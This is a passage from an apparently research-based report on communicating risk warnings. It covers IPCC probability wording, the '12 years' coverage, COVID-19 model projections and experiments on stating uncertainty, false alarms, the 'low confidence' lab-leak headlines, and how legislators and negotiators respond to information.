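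The IPCC rates confidence on a separate scale from probability, based on the quality of the evidence and how far experts agree. In 2021 it reported "medium confidence" that the Atlantic current would not collapse abruptly before 2100. *Climate scientists set the bar of proof too high* suggests that medium confidence is broadly equivalent to "more likely than not". A reader who applied this to the two reports could conclude that the risk of a collapse had risen from under 10% to almost 50%, although the IPCC had changed scales and given no such estimate.

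### Is "unlikely" the wrong word?

A newer criticism is that "unlikely" affects more than readers' probability estimates. In *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science* (2025), Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues studied the IPCC's negative terms, such as "unlikely", with more than 4,000 UK residents. According to the University of Essex's *Public trust in science undermined by IPCC risk language* (2025), these terms can make people think that scientists are divided and that their predictions are extreme or implausible.

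"Unlikely" draws attention to the reasons why something might not happen, while "a small probability", one of the alternatives that Juanchich (2020) studied, draws attention to the possibility that it might. If the chance of a very large rise in sea level is 20%, both phrases are accurate, but "unlikely" is more useful to a politician who wants to ignore the risk.

This finding and Budescu's can both be true if people answer questions about numbers differently from questions about scientists. Budescu's readers overestimated the probability of "unlikely" events, while Juanchich's seemed to dismiss them. Someone can guess that "unlikely" means 33% and still feel that the experts don't expect the event. A sponsor that measured only perceived probability would miss the damage to the report's credibility.

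### From emission pathways to "12 years"

In 2015 the governments that adopted the Paris Agreement asked the IPCC for a special report on global warming of 1.5°C and the emission pathways compatible with it. Small island states had pressed for this limit, and governments had agreed to pursue it without a clear idea of what it required. Commissioning a report on 1.5°C was bound to make readers see 1.5°C as a boundary.

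A pathway is a simulated future in which energy use, farming and emissions change from year to year. Because carbon dioxide accumulates in the atmosphere, peak warming depends mostly on the total amount that people emit. In the special report, published in October 2018, the IPCC estimated that the world could emit another 420 billion tonnes for a two-in-three chance of staying within 1.5°C, or 580 billion tonnes for an even chance. The world was emitting about 42 billion tonnes a year. At that rate, the two budgets would last

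420 / 42 = 10 years and 580 / 42 ≈ 14 years.

If emissions fell in a straight line to zero, the budgets would last twice as long, or about 20 and 28 years. This is roughly why the pathways that kept warming to 1.5°C, or exceeded it only slightly and temporarily, reached net zero around 2050. In these pathways, emissions in 2030 were about 45% below their 2010 level. The IPCC emphasized 2030 partly because countries' pledges under the Paris Agreement ran until then.

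The "12 years" in news coverage ran from 2018 to 2030, a milestone on the way to zero emissions. The Guardian's headline was "We have 12 years to limit climate change catastrophe, warns UN", and CNN wrote that the planet had "only until 2030". Both presented the milestone as the last date for preventing a catastrophe. The Guardian's article explained that the 12 years referred to the 1.5°C limit, so people who read beyond the headline had a fair chance of understanding the figure.

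The IPCC said that warming was likely to reach 1.5°C between 2030 and 2052 if it continued at the current rate, not that it would do so in 2030. Warming stood at about 1°C and was increasing by about 0.2°C a decade, so the remaining 0.5°C would take around 25 years. The report also did not describe a point beyond which action would be useless. Pathways that limited warming to 2°C needed a smaller emissions cut of about 25% by 2030.

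The report contained many worrying findings. It projected that 70 to 90% of the remaining warm-water coral reefs would disappear at 1.5°C of warming and more than 99% at 2°C. But comparisons between two levels of damage are harder to put in a headline than a countdown.

Public warnings soon shortened the countdown and described a larger threat. In January 2019 the American congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez said the world would end in 12 years if people did not address climate change, though she later mocked critics for taking her literally. In March a United Nations press release warned of "only 11 years left" to prevent irreversible damage. James Skea, a co-chair of the working group on limiting climate change, told the Associated Press that the panel "did not say we have 12 years left to save the world" and that there was "no cliff edge". Myles Allen, another of the report's authors,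 advised climate protesters to stop saying that something terrible would happen in 2030.

### What happens when a deadline passes

The effect of the 2030 date itself is uncertain. The large experiments on climate messages compare whole texts or exercises, and none described here tested the same text with and without a deadline. A near date could make the danger feel closer, which tends to strengthen belief in climate change. It could also make the task seem impossible, and fear-appeal theory predicts that some readers would then avoid the subject.

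Shinichiro Asayama and four colleagues argued in 2019 that a political deadline was dangerous because people might become cynical if it passed without a visible disaster. They based this on reasoning about politics and did not test it on readers. David Rode and Paul Fischbeck of Carnegie Mellon University later collected 79 predictions of climate catastrophe made since 1970 and found that the deadlines for 48 had passed by the end of 2020. They argued that repeated failures can undermine trust in the underlying science, but their list doesn't show how many people remember the failed predictions or whom they blame.

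IPCC leaders have set deadlines too. In 2007 Pachauri said that if there was no action before 2012, "that's too late". No poll shows whether the passing of that deadline affected trust in the IPCC. Any effect would be hard to separate from those of the leaked emails, the glacier error and the recession.

The type of deadline probably matters. If a scientist says that a city will be under water by a certain year, residents can check. The 2018 report's milestone, a 45% cut in emissions by 2030, is a condition for meeting a goal, and people won't be able to observe directly whether the world has met it. The world will almost certainly miss it, since global emissions were still around record levels in 2025. A careful reader would blame governments for that, not the IPCC. But someone who remembers only "12 years" may conclude that the scientists were wrong, and may blame the UN because headlines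 attributed the deadline to it.

The temperature limit causes a similar problem. The year 2024 was the first calendar year more than 1.5°C warmer than pre-industrial times, although the Paris limit refers to an average over many years. In 2023, the year he became the IPCC's chair, Skea said that the world would not end if warming exceeded 1.5°C but would be more dangerous. He also said that constantly telling people they are doomed paralyses them.

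### Dire warnings and a just world

The experiments most often cited for the view that alarm backfires are by the psychologists Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer. In *Apocalypse Soon?* (2011), they proposed that dire warnings threaten the belief that the world is just, orderly and stable. A disaster that harms innocent children is hard to reconcile with a just world, so people who hold that belief strongly may protect it by denying the disaster.

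*Global warming warnings can backfire*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes the first experiment. Feinberg and Willer measured students' political attitudes, scepticism about global warming and belief in a just world. The students then read a news article that ended with either warnings of severe consequences or possible solutions. Among those who believed strongly in a just world, the warnings increased scepticism and the solutions reduced it.

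In the second experiment, the psychologists tried to change people's belief that justice prevails. Scientific American's *Why dire climate warnings boost skepticism* reports that 45 people recruited online unscrambled sentences saying either that justice always prevails or that it often doesn't. After seeing alarming messages about global warming, those who had read that justice prevails were more sceptical than the others and less willing to reduce their own emissions.

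Forty-five is a very small number for such a claim. With about 22 or 23 people in each group, the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if its size was at least

(1.96 + 0.84) × √(2 / 22.5) ≈ 0.83 standard deviations.

In the review by Tannenbaum and colleagues, the average effect of fear appeals was about a third as large. An experiment this small would usually miss an effect of that size, and when small experiments do detect an effect, their estimates of it tend to be too large.

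In *The Effects of Dire and Solvable Messages on Belief in Climate Change* (Willer, Abeles and colleagues, 2021), Feinberg, Willer and their collaborators called the original studies underpowered and proposed several replications with 6,860 people in all. They also pointed out that public opinion about climate change had shifted since 2011. The original result is therefore a reasonable hypothesis about some readers, not a law of communication.

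### Eleven messages in 63 countries

Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024) tested alarm against other approaches in a much larger experiment, *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, and analysed answers from 59,440 people. They randomly assigned participants to one of 11 short interventions or to a passage from *Great Expectations*. One intervention was a text about the consequences of climate change in the "doom and gloom" style of many campaigns. Another tried to make climate change feel closer in time and place, and another asked participants to write a letter that a child would read in the future.

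Afterwards, participants rated the accuracy of four statements about climate change and their own support for nine policies. They also said whether they would share a fact about food and emissions on social media. Finally, they could complete up to eight pages of tedious number-checking, and the researchers paid for one real tree per page.

| Outcome | Most effective intervention | Its effect compared with no intervention | Effect of doom and gloom |
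|---|---|---|---|
| Belief | Making climate change feel closer | +2.3% | No average fall |
| Policy support | Letter to a future generation | +2.6% | No average fall, but a fall among people with low or moderate belief |
| Willingness to share | Doom and gloom | +12.1% | +12.1% |
| Tree planting | None | None | Fewer trees |

Doom and gloom increased sharing the most, but it was also one of several interventions that appeared to reduce the effort people put into tree planting. Whether a researcher would recommend it could therefore depend on which outcome they tested. The sharing result doesn't prove that a frightening headline spreads further, because participants were deciding whether to pass on a tip about eating less meat and dairy, not the gloomy text.

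The result for trees may be partly an artefact, because the interventions that reduced planting also took longest, and participants who had already spent several minutes on one may have wanted to finish. When Vlasceanu and colleagues adjusted for this, five other interventions appeared to increase planting, though some of the negative effects remained. Participants may also have felt helpless, since planting a tree can seem pointless just after reading about a global catastrophe.

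The fall in policy support among less convinced readers is the closest result here to Feinberg and Willer's backfire effect. But the researchers divided people by their belief in climate change rather than belief in a just world. The effect was also on support for policies, so it doesn't show that alarming texts turn believers into sceptics.

Average belief was already about 86 out of 100, which left little room for it to rise. All the participants included had also passed two attention checks, so a commissioned report that reached the public through headlines would probably change average belief even less.

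Later tests also suggest that stronger language has limits. Researchers in 27 countries told some people that scientists agree humans are causing climate change, and told others both this and that scientists agree it is a crisis. The second message did no better than the first. *A megastudy of behavioral interventions* (Goldwert, Constantino and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 interventions on 31,324 Americans and measured whether they would campaign, put pressure on politicians or give money. The most consistently effective intervention emphasised what people could achieve together and how good it would feel. It raised some kinds of advocacy by up to 10 percentage points.

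### Too cautious or too alarming?

Some researchers think the IPCC's main fault is caution. Herrando-Pérez (2019) argues that the panel's openness about uncertainty makes its reporting conservative. *Climate scientists set the bar of proof too high* contrasts climate science with civil courts, which commonly decide cases on whether something is more likely than not. Climate scientists often require much stronger evidence before they state a conclusion. If there were an 80% chance that warming had made a flood worse, a court could act on it, but a scientist who required 95% would report that a link was not established. The article recommends that the IPCC routinely use "more likely than not".

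Budescu's results support this case where the IPCC is confident, because readers take "very likely" to mean a lower probability than the panel intends. They count against it for unlikely dangers, whose probability readers already overestimate. The glacier error also shows that the panel can overstate a danger.

The evidence that alarm damages scientists' credibility is weaker than supporters of this claim suggest. Feinberg and Willer measured scepticism about global warming, and Vlasceanu and colleagues measured belief, support and action, but neither study measured trust in the people who issued the warning. *Megastudy testing 20 information interventions to strengthen trust in climate scientists*, the plan for a new American experiment, notes that there is little evidence on what builds such trust. It cites one study in which people trusted climate scientists less after reading a message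 about the need to change behaviour or policy. That result is consistent with the InterAcademy Council's warning about IPCC leaders who advocate policies, but a frightening description may not have the same effect as a call for action.

Much of the argument for stronger language is an argument for clearer language. The IPCC could have written that there was "a small probability (less than 10%)" of an abrupt change in the Atlantic current this century. This would draw attention to the danger without setting a deadline, and would give readers who imagine a one-in-three chance a number to correct their guess. Budescu tested the numbers and Juanchich tested the wording in separate experiments, so how well the two work together is still unknown.

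## Pandemic models: worst cases, stated uncertainty and reversals

A pandemic model can look wrong within weeks, sometimes because governments acted on it, whereas few readers of a climate projection for 2100 will live to check it. The best-known pandemic model appeared in the ninth COVID-19 report by epidemiologists at Imperial College London, published on 16 March 2020. The report included an estimate that about 510,000 people in Great Britain and 2.2 million in the United States would die if nobody did anything about the virus.

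### What Report 9 assumed

The British government helped to pay for the research behind the Imperial report and used it, though the report did not come from a contract like Gladstone's. In *Impact of non-pharmaceutical interventions (NPIs) to reduce COVID-19 mortality and healthcare demand*, Ferguson, Laydon and colleagues (2020) listed public research bodies among their funders and wrote that their results had informed British policy in the preceding weeks. The report is also among the papers of SAGE, the group of scientists who advise the government in emergencies.

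The estimate of deaths depended on two main numbers. One was the basic reproduction number, R₀, which is how many people each infected person infects on average when nobody is immune. The Imperial group set it at 2.4. If everyone mixed at random, the share *z* of the population who eventually caught the virus would satisfy

z = 1 − e^(−2.4z),

which gives about 88%. The Imperial simulation placed people in households, schools and workplaces, where they keep meeting the same contacts, and it produced 81%.

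The other number was the infection fatality ratio, the share of infected people who die, which the group estimated at 0.9%. For a population of about 65 million, a rough calculation gives

65 million × 0.81 × 0.009 ≈ 470,000 deaths.

The simulation's total was a little higher because it handled age in more detail. The risk of death ranged from 0.002% for children under 10 to 9.3% for people over 80.

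The estimate of British deaths depended on two uncertain inputs, R₀ and the fatality ratio. Varying R₀ from 2.0 to 2.6 gave totals from 410,000 to 550,000. The 95% interval for the fatality ratio was 0.4% to 1.4%, and scaling the deaths to that interval gives roughly 230,000 to 790,000. Ferguson and colleagues printed the interval for the fatality ratio above a table, but gave the total number of deaths only as "approximately 510,000".

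They were much clearer that the figure applied in the "(unlikely) absence of any control measures or spontaneous changes in individual behaviour". This made it a baseline for comparing policies. It was not quite a worst case, since it left out any extra deaths from overwhelmed hospitals.

| Scenario | Deaths in Great Britain | Deaths in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| No controls and no change in behaviour | 510,000 | 2.2 million |
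| Mitigation: isolating cases, quarantining households and distancing over-70s | about 250,000 | 1.1 to 1.2 million |
| Suppression: four measures together, including school closures, for two years | 8,700 to 39,000 | no figure given |

The range in the last row depends on how many intensive-care cases were needed to trigger restrictions. The comparison between mitigation and suppression was the report's main finding, because mitigation was close to what Britain had been planning. As with Gladstone's "extinction-level threat", the figure that became famous is missing from the summary, which includes only the "hundreds of thousands of deaths" that mitigation would probably result in.

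### How a baseline became a failed forecast

Healthcare Purchasing News, an American trade magazine, presented the 2.2 million deaths as a prediction in its headline, although its article kept the word "unmitigated". The university's own publicity was not especially cautious. The fact-checking site Truth or Fiction (2020) quotes a press release in which Neil Ferguson, who led the research, promised "concrete estimates of the scale of the threat". President Trump later cited the 2.2 million figure repeatedly, usually to argue that a much lower death toll would be a success.

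On 25 March, two days after Britain went into lockdown, Ferguson told a parliamentary committee that deaths would probably stay below 20,000. The report's table of suppression policies already included totals above and below that figure, and Ferguson was now using a different scenario because the government had changed its policy. American commentators presented his estimate as a retreat from half a million, and Deborah Birx, the White House coronavirus coordinator, said on 26 March that Imperial had "adjusted" its number.

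The low figure proved far too low. British hospitals had recorded 20,000 deaths within a month, and by March 2022 more than 150,000 people in the United Kingdom had died of COVID-19. Part of the gap arose because governments did not follow the modelled policy, which would have brought restrictions back whenever intensive-care cases passed a threshold. Even so, the low figure is a better example of a failed forecast than the high one.

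A better criticism of the do-nothing scenario is that people would have changed their behaviour without orders, which Ferguson and colleagues themselves thought "highly likely". Sweden closed much less than Britain, and researchers who applied a similar model to it projected tens of thousands of deaths by July 2020. About 5,500 people had died there by then.

The same difficulty affects claims of success. NIHR Imperial BRC's *Non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19 in Europe* (2020) reports a later Imperial estimate that measures such as lockdown had saved 3.1 million lives in eleven countries by early May, including 470,000 in the UK. Researchers make such estimates by comparing the actual death toll with that of a hypothetical epidemic without the measures. If they leave out the precautions people would have taken anyway, they overstate how many lives the measures saved.

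### When politicians attack or exaggerate a model

In May and June 2020, during the American debate over COVID-19 models, Sarah Kreps and Doug Kriner, political scientists at Cornell University, ran five survey experiments with more than 6,000 adults. They measured confidence in science generally and support for using the models to guide reopening. Cornell described the results in *Sensational COVID-19 communication erodes confidence in science* (2020).

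Among respondents who read a quotation in which Andrew Cuomo, the Democratic governor of New York, disparaged the models, support for using them to guide reopening fell by 13%, and support for science in general also fell. Criticism from Republicans had no effect. Kreps and Kriner's explanation is that people already expected Republicans to attack the models and so learned nothing from the criticism.

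This resembles the Nerpo experiment, in which a judge gained credibility by criticising the government that had appointed him. But surprise cannot be the whole explanation, because several Republican governors had also acted unexpectedly by breaking with their party to support COVID-19 science, and reading about them did not raise anyone's confidence. Cuomo was giving televised briefings almost daily at the time, so he may have had an authority on the subject that the other politicians lacked.

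Kreps and Kriner also tested catastrophizing, their term for stressing the most alarming projections and ignoring the uncertainty. Their example was an article in The Atlantic that called Georgia's reopening an "experiment in human sacrifice". Such language raised support for using models by 21%, mainly among people with less scientific knowledge. The title of Cornell's news item is therefore nearly the opposite of the experiment's immediate result. The erosion that worried Kreps and Kriner comes later, if the projections prove wrong. They conclude in their abstract that such a reversal may shrink the gains from playing down uncertainty or even reduce trust in science.

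In their experiments, Kreps and Kriner also found that people who saw a projection of COVID-19 deaths as a range expressed less trust in scientists than people who saw a single number. They thought that a range might be "more intellectually honest" but would reduce public confidence. If they are right, modellers lose trust whichever way they present a projection, so the size of the immediate loss matters.

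### Ranges, vague sentences and "about"

A series of experiments published in the same month as Report 9 suggests that stating uncertainty in numbers reduces trust only slightly. In the first experiment in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020), 1,122 people read a short text about British unemployment, tigers in India or global warming. Everyone who read the unemployment text saw an official estimate of 1,484,000 people out of work. Some also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, and others read that there was "some uncertainty" and that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower". The table shows average ratings on a seven-point scale across the three topics.

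| Version | Trust in the number | Trust in the report's writers |
|---|---|---|
| Single number | 4.52 | 4.55 |
| Number with a range | 4.31 | 4.58 |
| Number with a vague sentence | 3.51 | 4.19 |

When the researchers pooled four such experiments, a range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations and trust in the source by only 0.03. The vague sentence, which said the number could be "somewhat higher or lower", lowered them by 0.55 and 0.21. The difference is understandable, because a range shows readers how wrong the figure could be, while the vague sentence makes them guess.

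Adding the single word "estimated" or "around" did not reduce trust, but it didn't make people think the number was less certain either. If a press officer writes "about 510,000", readers will therefore probably not realize that the figure is uncertain.

The researchers also tested a numerical range in a real news article. In October 2019 the BBC's website randomly showed readers different versions of an article on unemployment, and 1,531 of them answered questions about it. Those who read that the rate was between 3.7% and 4.1% thought the figure less certain than those who read only 3.9%, but they trusted it and the statisticians just as much. These readers had volunteered, and they already rated the statisticians highly.

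Findings about unemployment statistics may not apply to a deadly virus, so Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, repeated the test with COVID-19 figures in the first months of the pandemic. They told 10,519 people in 12 countries that about 17% of people in their seventies who caught the virus needed hospital care. Adding a range of 10% to 34% lowered trust in the number by 0.15 points on a seven-point scale and had no clear effect on trust in the people who produced it. A vague statement that the number was uncertain lowered trust in the number by 0.26 points and trust in its producers by 0.12 points.

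Their second experiment used Imperial College's own figures. In May 2020, 2,309 British adults read either how many people were dying each day or how many Imperial expected to die each day in the following week. The forecast was 591 deaths a day, with a range from 371 to 1,081. Stating even this wide a range had no detectable effect on trust in the number or its source, and participants trusted forecasts no less than current figures.

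This seems to contradict Kreps and Kriner, but they asked Americans about scientists in general, at a time when the subject was bitterly partisan, whereas Kerr and colleagues asked about the people behind one number. The British experiment could also have missed small effects, because its chance of detecting a difference smaller than 0.26 standard deviations was below 95%.

Other research mostly supports the more optimistic result. *The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources* (Dries, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) pooled 28 studies and found no overall effect on trust in the source, and no significant effect in 23 of them. Opposite reactions could still average out to near zero. The effect may depend on whether the evidence fits what people already believe, as the title of Dries, McDowell and colleagues (2025), *The effect of uncertainty communication on public trust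 depends on belief–evidence consistency*, indicates. Someone who fears a virus may dislike a range that seems to weaken the warning, while a sceptic may welcome the same range as honest. Van der Bles and colleagues looked for a similar pattern with immigration figures and did not find one.

Some kinds of uncertainty do reduce trust. Gretton and Mastroianni (2025), in *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion*, distinguish between margins of error, gaps in knowledge and disagreement among experts, and conclude that people often react badly to disagreement. In one study they review, conflicting messages about red meat and cancer lowered trust in scientists. A government with several modelling groups may therefore do better to publish one range that covers all their results than to let the groups argue in the newspapers, provided the range doesn't hide a real dispute.

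### What a revision costs

In November 2020, Batteux, Bilovich and colleagues asked 328 people in Britain to imagine a government representative announcing a COVID-19 vaccine (*Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic*, 2022). Half read a confident statement that the vaccine was 60% effective and that the government would be able to lift restrictions. The others read that it was between 50% and 70% effective, that the data did not allow a more precise figure, and that the government "may" be able to lift restrictions. Everyone then learned that the most reliable research put effectiveness nearer to 40%.

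Both groups trusted the representative equally at first, so admitting uncertainty did not reduce their initial trust. After the bad news, trust fell in both groups, but it fell further among those who had heard the confident version, by 0.34 standard deviations. Their willingness to take the vaccine also dropped further.

The true figure of 40% was below the single number and outside the range, so the uncertain announcement was also wrong, but participants still reacted less negatively to it. The range may not explain all of the difference, because the confident speaker had also made bigger promises about ending restrictions. Participants may have been reacting more to the broken promise than to the missing range. They were mostly women, with an average age of 35, and had little trust in the government to begin with.

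In *When evidence changes*, Dries, McDowell and colleagues tested a different reversal with 800 people. A fictitious health authority announced that a new vaccine had no link to heart inflammation, and later evidence overturned this. As before, admitting uncertainty in the first announcement protected the authority against a loss of trust.

These results allow a rough estimate of when candour pays. If stating uncertainty costs *c* in trust immediately and saves *s* after a revision, and the probability of a revision is *q*, it pays when

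q × s > c.

With the 0.34 from the vaccine experiment as *s*, and the pooled losses of trust in the source from van der Bles and colleagues as *c*, a range is worth stating if the chance of a revision is above

0.03 / 0.34 ≈ 9%.

For a vague sentence, the chance of revision would have to be above 0.21 / 0.34, or about 62%. These thresholds are approximate because the numbers come from different experiments. But the chance that researchers will revise a model of a new virus in the virus's first month is surely well above 9%.

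### Do false alarms make people ignore later warnings?

In July 2009 the British government published planning figures for swine flu. In its "reasonable worst case", 30% of the population would fall ill and 0.35% of those people would die:

61 million × 0.30 × 0.0035 ≈ 64,000.

Officials put the worst case at 65,000 deaths. Their lower figure, about 3,100, assumed that far fewer people would fall ill and that a smaller share of them would die. They cut the worst case to 19,000 in September and to 1,000 in October. Dame Deirdre Hine's official review the following year counted 457 deaths and judged the government's response proportionate.

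People who remember the 65,000 figure may ignore the next warning. The swine flu outbreak provides a little evidence for this. In a telephone survey of 997 British adults in May 2009, James Rubin and his colleagues found that people who thought claims about the outbreak were exaggerated were less likely to have changed their behaviour. But some of them may have called the danger exaggerated because they didn't want to change their habits.

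Commentators remembered the 65,000 figure and used it against the new ones. In April 2020 the Spectator magazine included it in a list of awkward questions for Ferguson, who had advised the government in 2009. The public apparently did not hold it against the government for long, since most people in Britain obeyed the first lockdown. But their obedience is poor evidence about the effect of false alarms, because by then people had seen Italian hospitals fill up and the police could fine those who went out without good reason.

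Weather warnings make a better test because forecasters issue so many of them. The economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter reported in 2009 that tornadoes killed more people in parts of the United States where a larger share of past warnings had been false alarms. A one-standard-deviation increase in that share was associated with 12 to 29% more deaths. A decade later, however, JungKyu Rhys Lim and colleagues surveyed 4,162 residents of the American south-east and found that the local false-alarm rate did not predict whether people said they took shelter. Residents also thought warnings were more accurate than they were.

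Deaths are a more convincing measure than survey answers, but places with many false alarms may differ in other ways. Repeated false alarms probably do some harm. Pandemic warnings are much rarer than tornado warnings, so it is less clear that one unrealised worst case does harm too.

Failed warnings may also reduce trust in the forecaster more than they reduce belief in the danger. Batteux and colleagues describe a study in which investors lost trust in forecasters who had been wrong without admitting uncertainty, but kept their money in the investment.

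Much depends on whether people understood the warning as a forecast. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 30% chance that a government adviser always exaggerates, and that an honest adviser's forecasts come true 80% of the time. If she takes 65,000 deaths as a forecast and they don't happen, the probability that the adviser exaggerates rises to

0.30 / (0.30 + 0.70 × 0.20) ≈ 68%.

If she had understood that an honest adviser gave the worst case only a 5% chance, it would barely change:

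0.30 / (0.30 + 0.70 × 0.95) ≈ 31%.

A headline that leaves out "worst case" can therefore cost an adviser credibility months later, when the disaster doesn't arrive.

### "Low confidence" in the headlines

On 26 February 2023 the Wall Street Journal reported that the US Energy Department, previously undecided about the origin of COVID-19, now considered a laboratory leak in China the most likely source. This judgement, made with "low confidence", appeared in a classified five-page report. The newspaper relied on people who had read the report, and nobody published the text.

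"Most likely" compares the possible origins, while "low confidence" describes the evidence, a distinction the IPCC also makes with its separate scales for probability and confidence. Two Harvard researchers, quoted in a PolitiFact article republished by Poynter (2023), define low confidence as meaning that the evidence is "too fragmented or poorly corroborated to make solid analytic inferences". The department was saying which explanation it would choose if it had to, and that new information could easily change its mind.

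KFF Health News' *Energy Department Shifts Assessment On Covid Origins To ‘Likely’ Lab Leak* collected news headlines about the assessment. The Wall Street Journal's and the New York Times' headlines kept "most likely" but left out "low confidence", while NBC's included "low confidence". Two other headlines also left out the confidence level: The Week's *U.S. Energy Department reportedly backs COVID-19 Chinese lab leak theory* and Fox News' *Another US agency assesses COVID-19 origin likely a Chinese 'lab leak'* (Wallace, 2023). Fortune (2023) gave it only in the text of the article.

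As with the Gladstone report, the finding was attributed to a larger body as it spread. According to Poynter, a caption on Tucker Carlson's Fox News programme read "Biden admin: Corona leaked from the China lab". Congressman Jim Jordan wrote that "the government" had caught up with what "Real America" already knew. But the agencies disagreed. In 2021 four had favoured natural transmission with low confidence, one had favoured a laboratory incident with moderate confidence, and three had been undecided. The Energy Department was the only one reported at the time to have changed its position, though the CIA followed in January 2025, also with low confidence. The Associated Press (2023) observed that the news also revived misleading claims about vaccines and masks, which were unrelated to the department's finding.

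Morning Consult had almost finished a survey on the origins of COVID-19 when the story broke. It interviewed 2,201 American adults on 24 to 26 February, and 44% believed that the virus had leaked from a Wuhan laboratory, almost the same share as in June 2021 (Morning Consult, *As Debate Over COVID-19 Origins Heats Up Again*). A week later the share was 51% (Morning Consult, *Record-High Share of Americans Believe the Coronavirus Leaked From Chinese Lab*, 2023). With samples of this size, the margin of error for the change is about 3 points, so the rise is unlikely to be due to chance.

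The rise was largest among Democrats, at 10 points (from 32% to 42%), compared with 5 points among Republicans and 4 among independents. Democrats may have found the claim more believable from a department in the Biden administration than from Republicans in Congress, just as Cuomo's criticism of models had more influence than Republican criticism. A larger share of Democrats also remained to be persuaded, since about two thirds of Republicans already believed the claim.

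The Energy Department's report may not have caused all of the change in belief. Two days after the story appeared, the FBI's director said publicly that the bureau had long thought the pandemic most likely began with a laboratory incident, and China's angry response kept the subject in the news. Only 49% of respondents had heard "a lot" or "some" about the original story.

Other polls have much older baselines. The Washington Times (2023) concluded from a TIPP Insights poll that the two agencies had "swayed the public", although the previous figure was more than a year old. YouGov (2023) found that belief in a laboratory origin had risen over almost two years, but noted that similar shares had held it before the news about the department.

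| Pollster | Earlier figure | March 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Morning Consult | 44% (late February 2023) | 51% |
| TIPP Insights | 47% (late 2021 to early 2022) | 52% |
| YouGov | 59% (May to June 2021) | 66% |

YouGov's figures are higher partly because it asked whether the claim was definitely or probably true, whereas Morning Consult asked people to choose between explanations. Fox News found that 41% of Democrats believed in a laboratory origin in both 2021 and 2023, so the jump Morning Consult recorded among Democrats may have been brief.

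The pollsters did not ask whether people had noticed the words "low confidence". The experiments on ranges can't fill this gap, because they did not test labels for the quality of evidence. Researchers would need to show some readers NBC's headline and others the New York Times', then ask both groups to rate the likelihood of a leak and the quality of the evidence. They should also vary the word "classified", since the experiments on secrecy suggest it may make weak evidence look stronger.

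People could believe the department's conclusion without trusting the government much. Before the news broke, only half of Americans trusted US intelligence agencies to be honest about the virus's origins. In a later YouGov poll, reported by Mahoning Matters, 57% thought the virus had definitely or probably come from a Chinese laboratory, and 60% had little or no trust in what the government said about its origins.

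## How officials, legislators and experts respond

Governments commission risk reports mainly to inform officials, but most of the experiments described so far recruited ordinary readers, so their results may not apply to elites (people with unusual influence on policy, such as legislators, negotiators and leading experts). Elites are hard to study because there are few of them, most ignore surveys, and assistants often read their email for them.

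### Why elites might react differently

Elites often know something about a danger before a report on it appears. A climate negotiator who has seen a forecast ten times learns little from seeing it again, so it should change her mind less than a newcomer's. She is also more likely to notice when a headline has left out the qualifier "in a worst case".

Legislators and officials also have to consider what they could do with a report. Greg Allen's comments on Gladstone's proposed training ban, for example, were about its political chances. A legislator may privately accept a warning but ignore it because her party dislikes the remedy or her voters care more about rent, so her public statements are a poor guide to what she believes.

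Few legislators will read a 247-page report themselves. In *Legislating while Learning*, Zelizer (2018) studied three common ways they learn about proposals: staff briefings, cues from colleagues and group discussion. In each case somebody else can choose what to mention, so an aide's one-page summary may matter more to a legislator than the headline.

Officials can also question a report's authors. The officials the Harris brothers briefed could have asked them how likely the worst case was. But private meetings also let authors persuade officials in ways that don't appear in any published text.

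Theories of lobbying and legislative committees assume that information affects which policies legislators support. *How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information?* (Zelizer, 2018) reported that there was little direct evidence for this assumption. Researchers have since tested parts of the process, from opening an email to adopting a policy.

### Six emails to 7,300 legislators

In late 2021 the political scientists Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff worked with a non-partisan AI think tank to email every state legislator in the United States, about 7,300 people. They randomly sent six versions of the message, each with an invitation to a webinar on AI (Schiff and Schiff 2024, *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important*).

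Some legislators received an email with a narrative, such as the story of Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition software, or an account of growing competition between the United States and China. Others received neutral expert information with a fact sheet. These emails stressed either economics and geopolitics or social and ethical effects. A control group received only basic background about the think tank and a link to its website.

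The researchers recorded whether legislators clicked on the story or fact sheet, clicked to register for the webinar, or attended it. Narratives raised this engagement by 30% compared with the control group, and expert information raised it by about as much. Legislators in both parties were as interested in social effects as in economic ones.

The 30% is a relative increase, so if 10% of the control group had engaged, the figure for narratives would be 13%. The apparent tie between narratives and expert information is also less certain than it sounds. If each type of email had gone to 2,400 legislators and 13% of both groups had engaged, the margin of error for the difference would be

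1.96 × √(2 × 0.13 × 0.87 / 2,400) ≈ 1.9 points.

That is more than half of the three-point gain over the control group, so one approach could have been noticeably better than the other.

Schiff and Schiff call the narratives "persuasive", but their experiment measured attention rather than belief. A legislator who clicks on a story about a wrongful arrest may be curious, may want to argue with it, or may have an aide who opens everything. The experiment is therefore closer to a test of agenda-setting than of framing. None of the narratives Schiff and Schiff describe mentioned extinction, and the emails went out a year before ChatGPT's release, when few legislators had firm views on AI.

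Legislatures with more staff and longer sessions engaged much more than others. Schiff and Schiff see a dilemma here, because the legislatures with the least access to information arguably need it most. A sponsor that simply emails its report to every legislator may mostly reach those who already have advisers.

### Climate negotiators and the models

Another experiment measured policymakers' beliefs. For *COP21 Climate Negotiators’ Responses to Climate Model Forecasts* (2017), Bosetti, Weber and colleagues interviewed 217 people representing more than 100 countries at the Paris climate summit in December 2015. Over half were climate negotiators, including eight heads of delegation.

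Bosetti and colleagues first asked each participant how likely global warming by 2100 was to fall into each of four ranges, the lowest being below 2°C. They then showed each participant climate models' forecasts in one of three formats, chosen at random, and asked for the probabilities again.

The policymakers gave the forecasts less weight than their own earlier beliefs. A simple way to describe this is

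new estimate = *w* × forecast + (1 − *w*) × old estimate,

where *w* is the weight on the forecast, here less than one half. In an invented example, a negotiator thinks there is a 20% chance of more than 3°C of warming, and the models imply 60%. With a weight of 0.4 she would move to 36%, and with a weight of 0.6 she would move to 44%.

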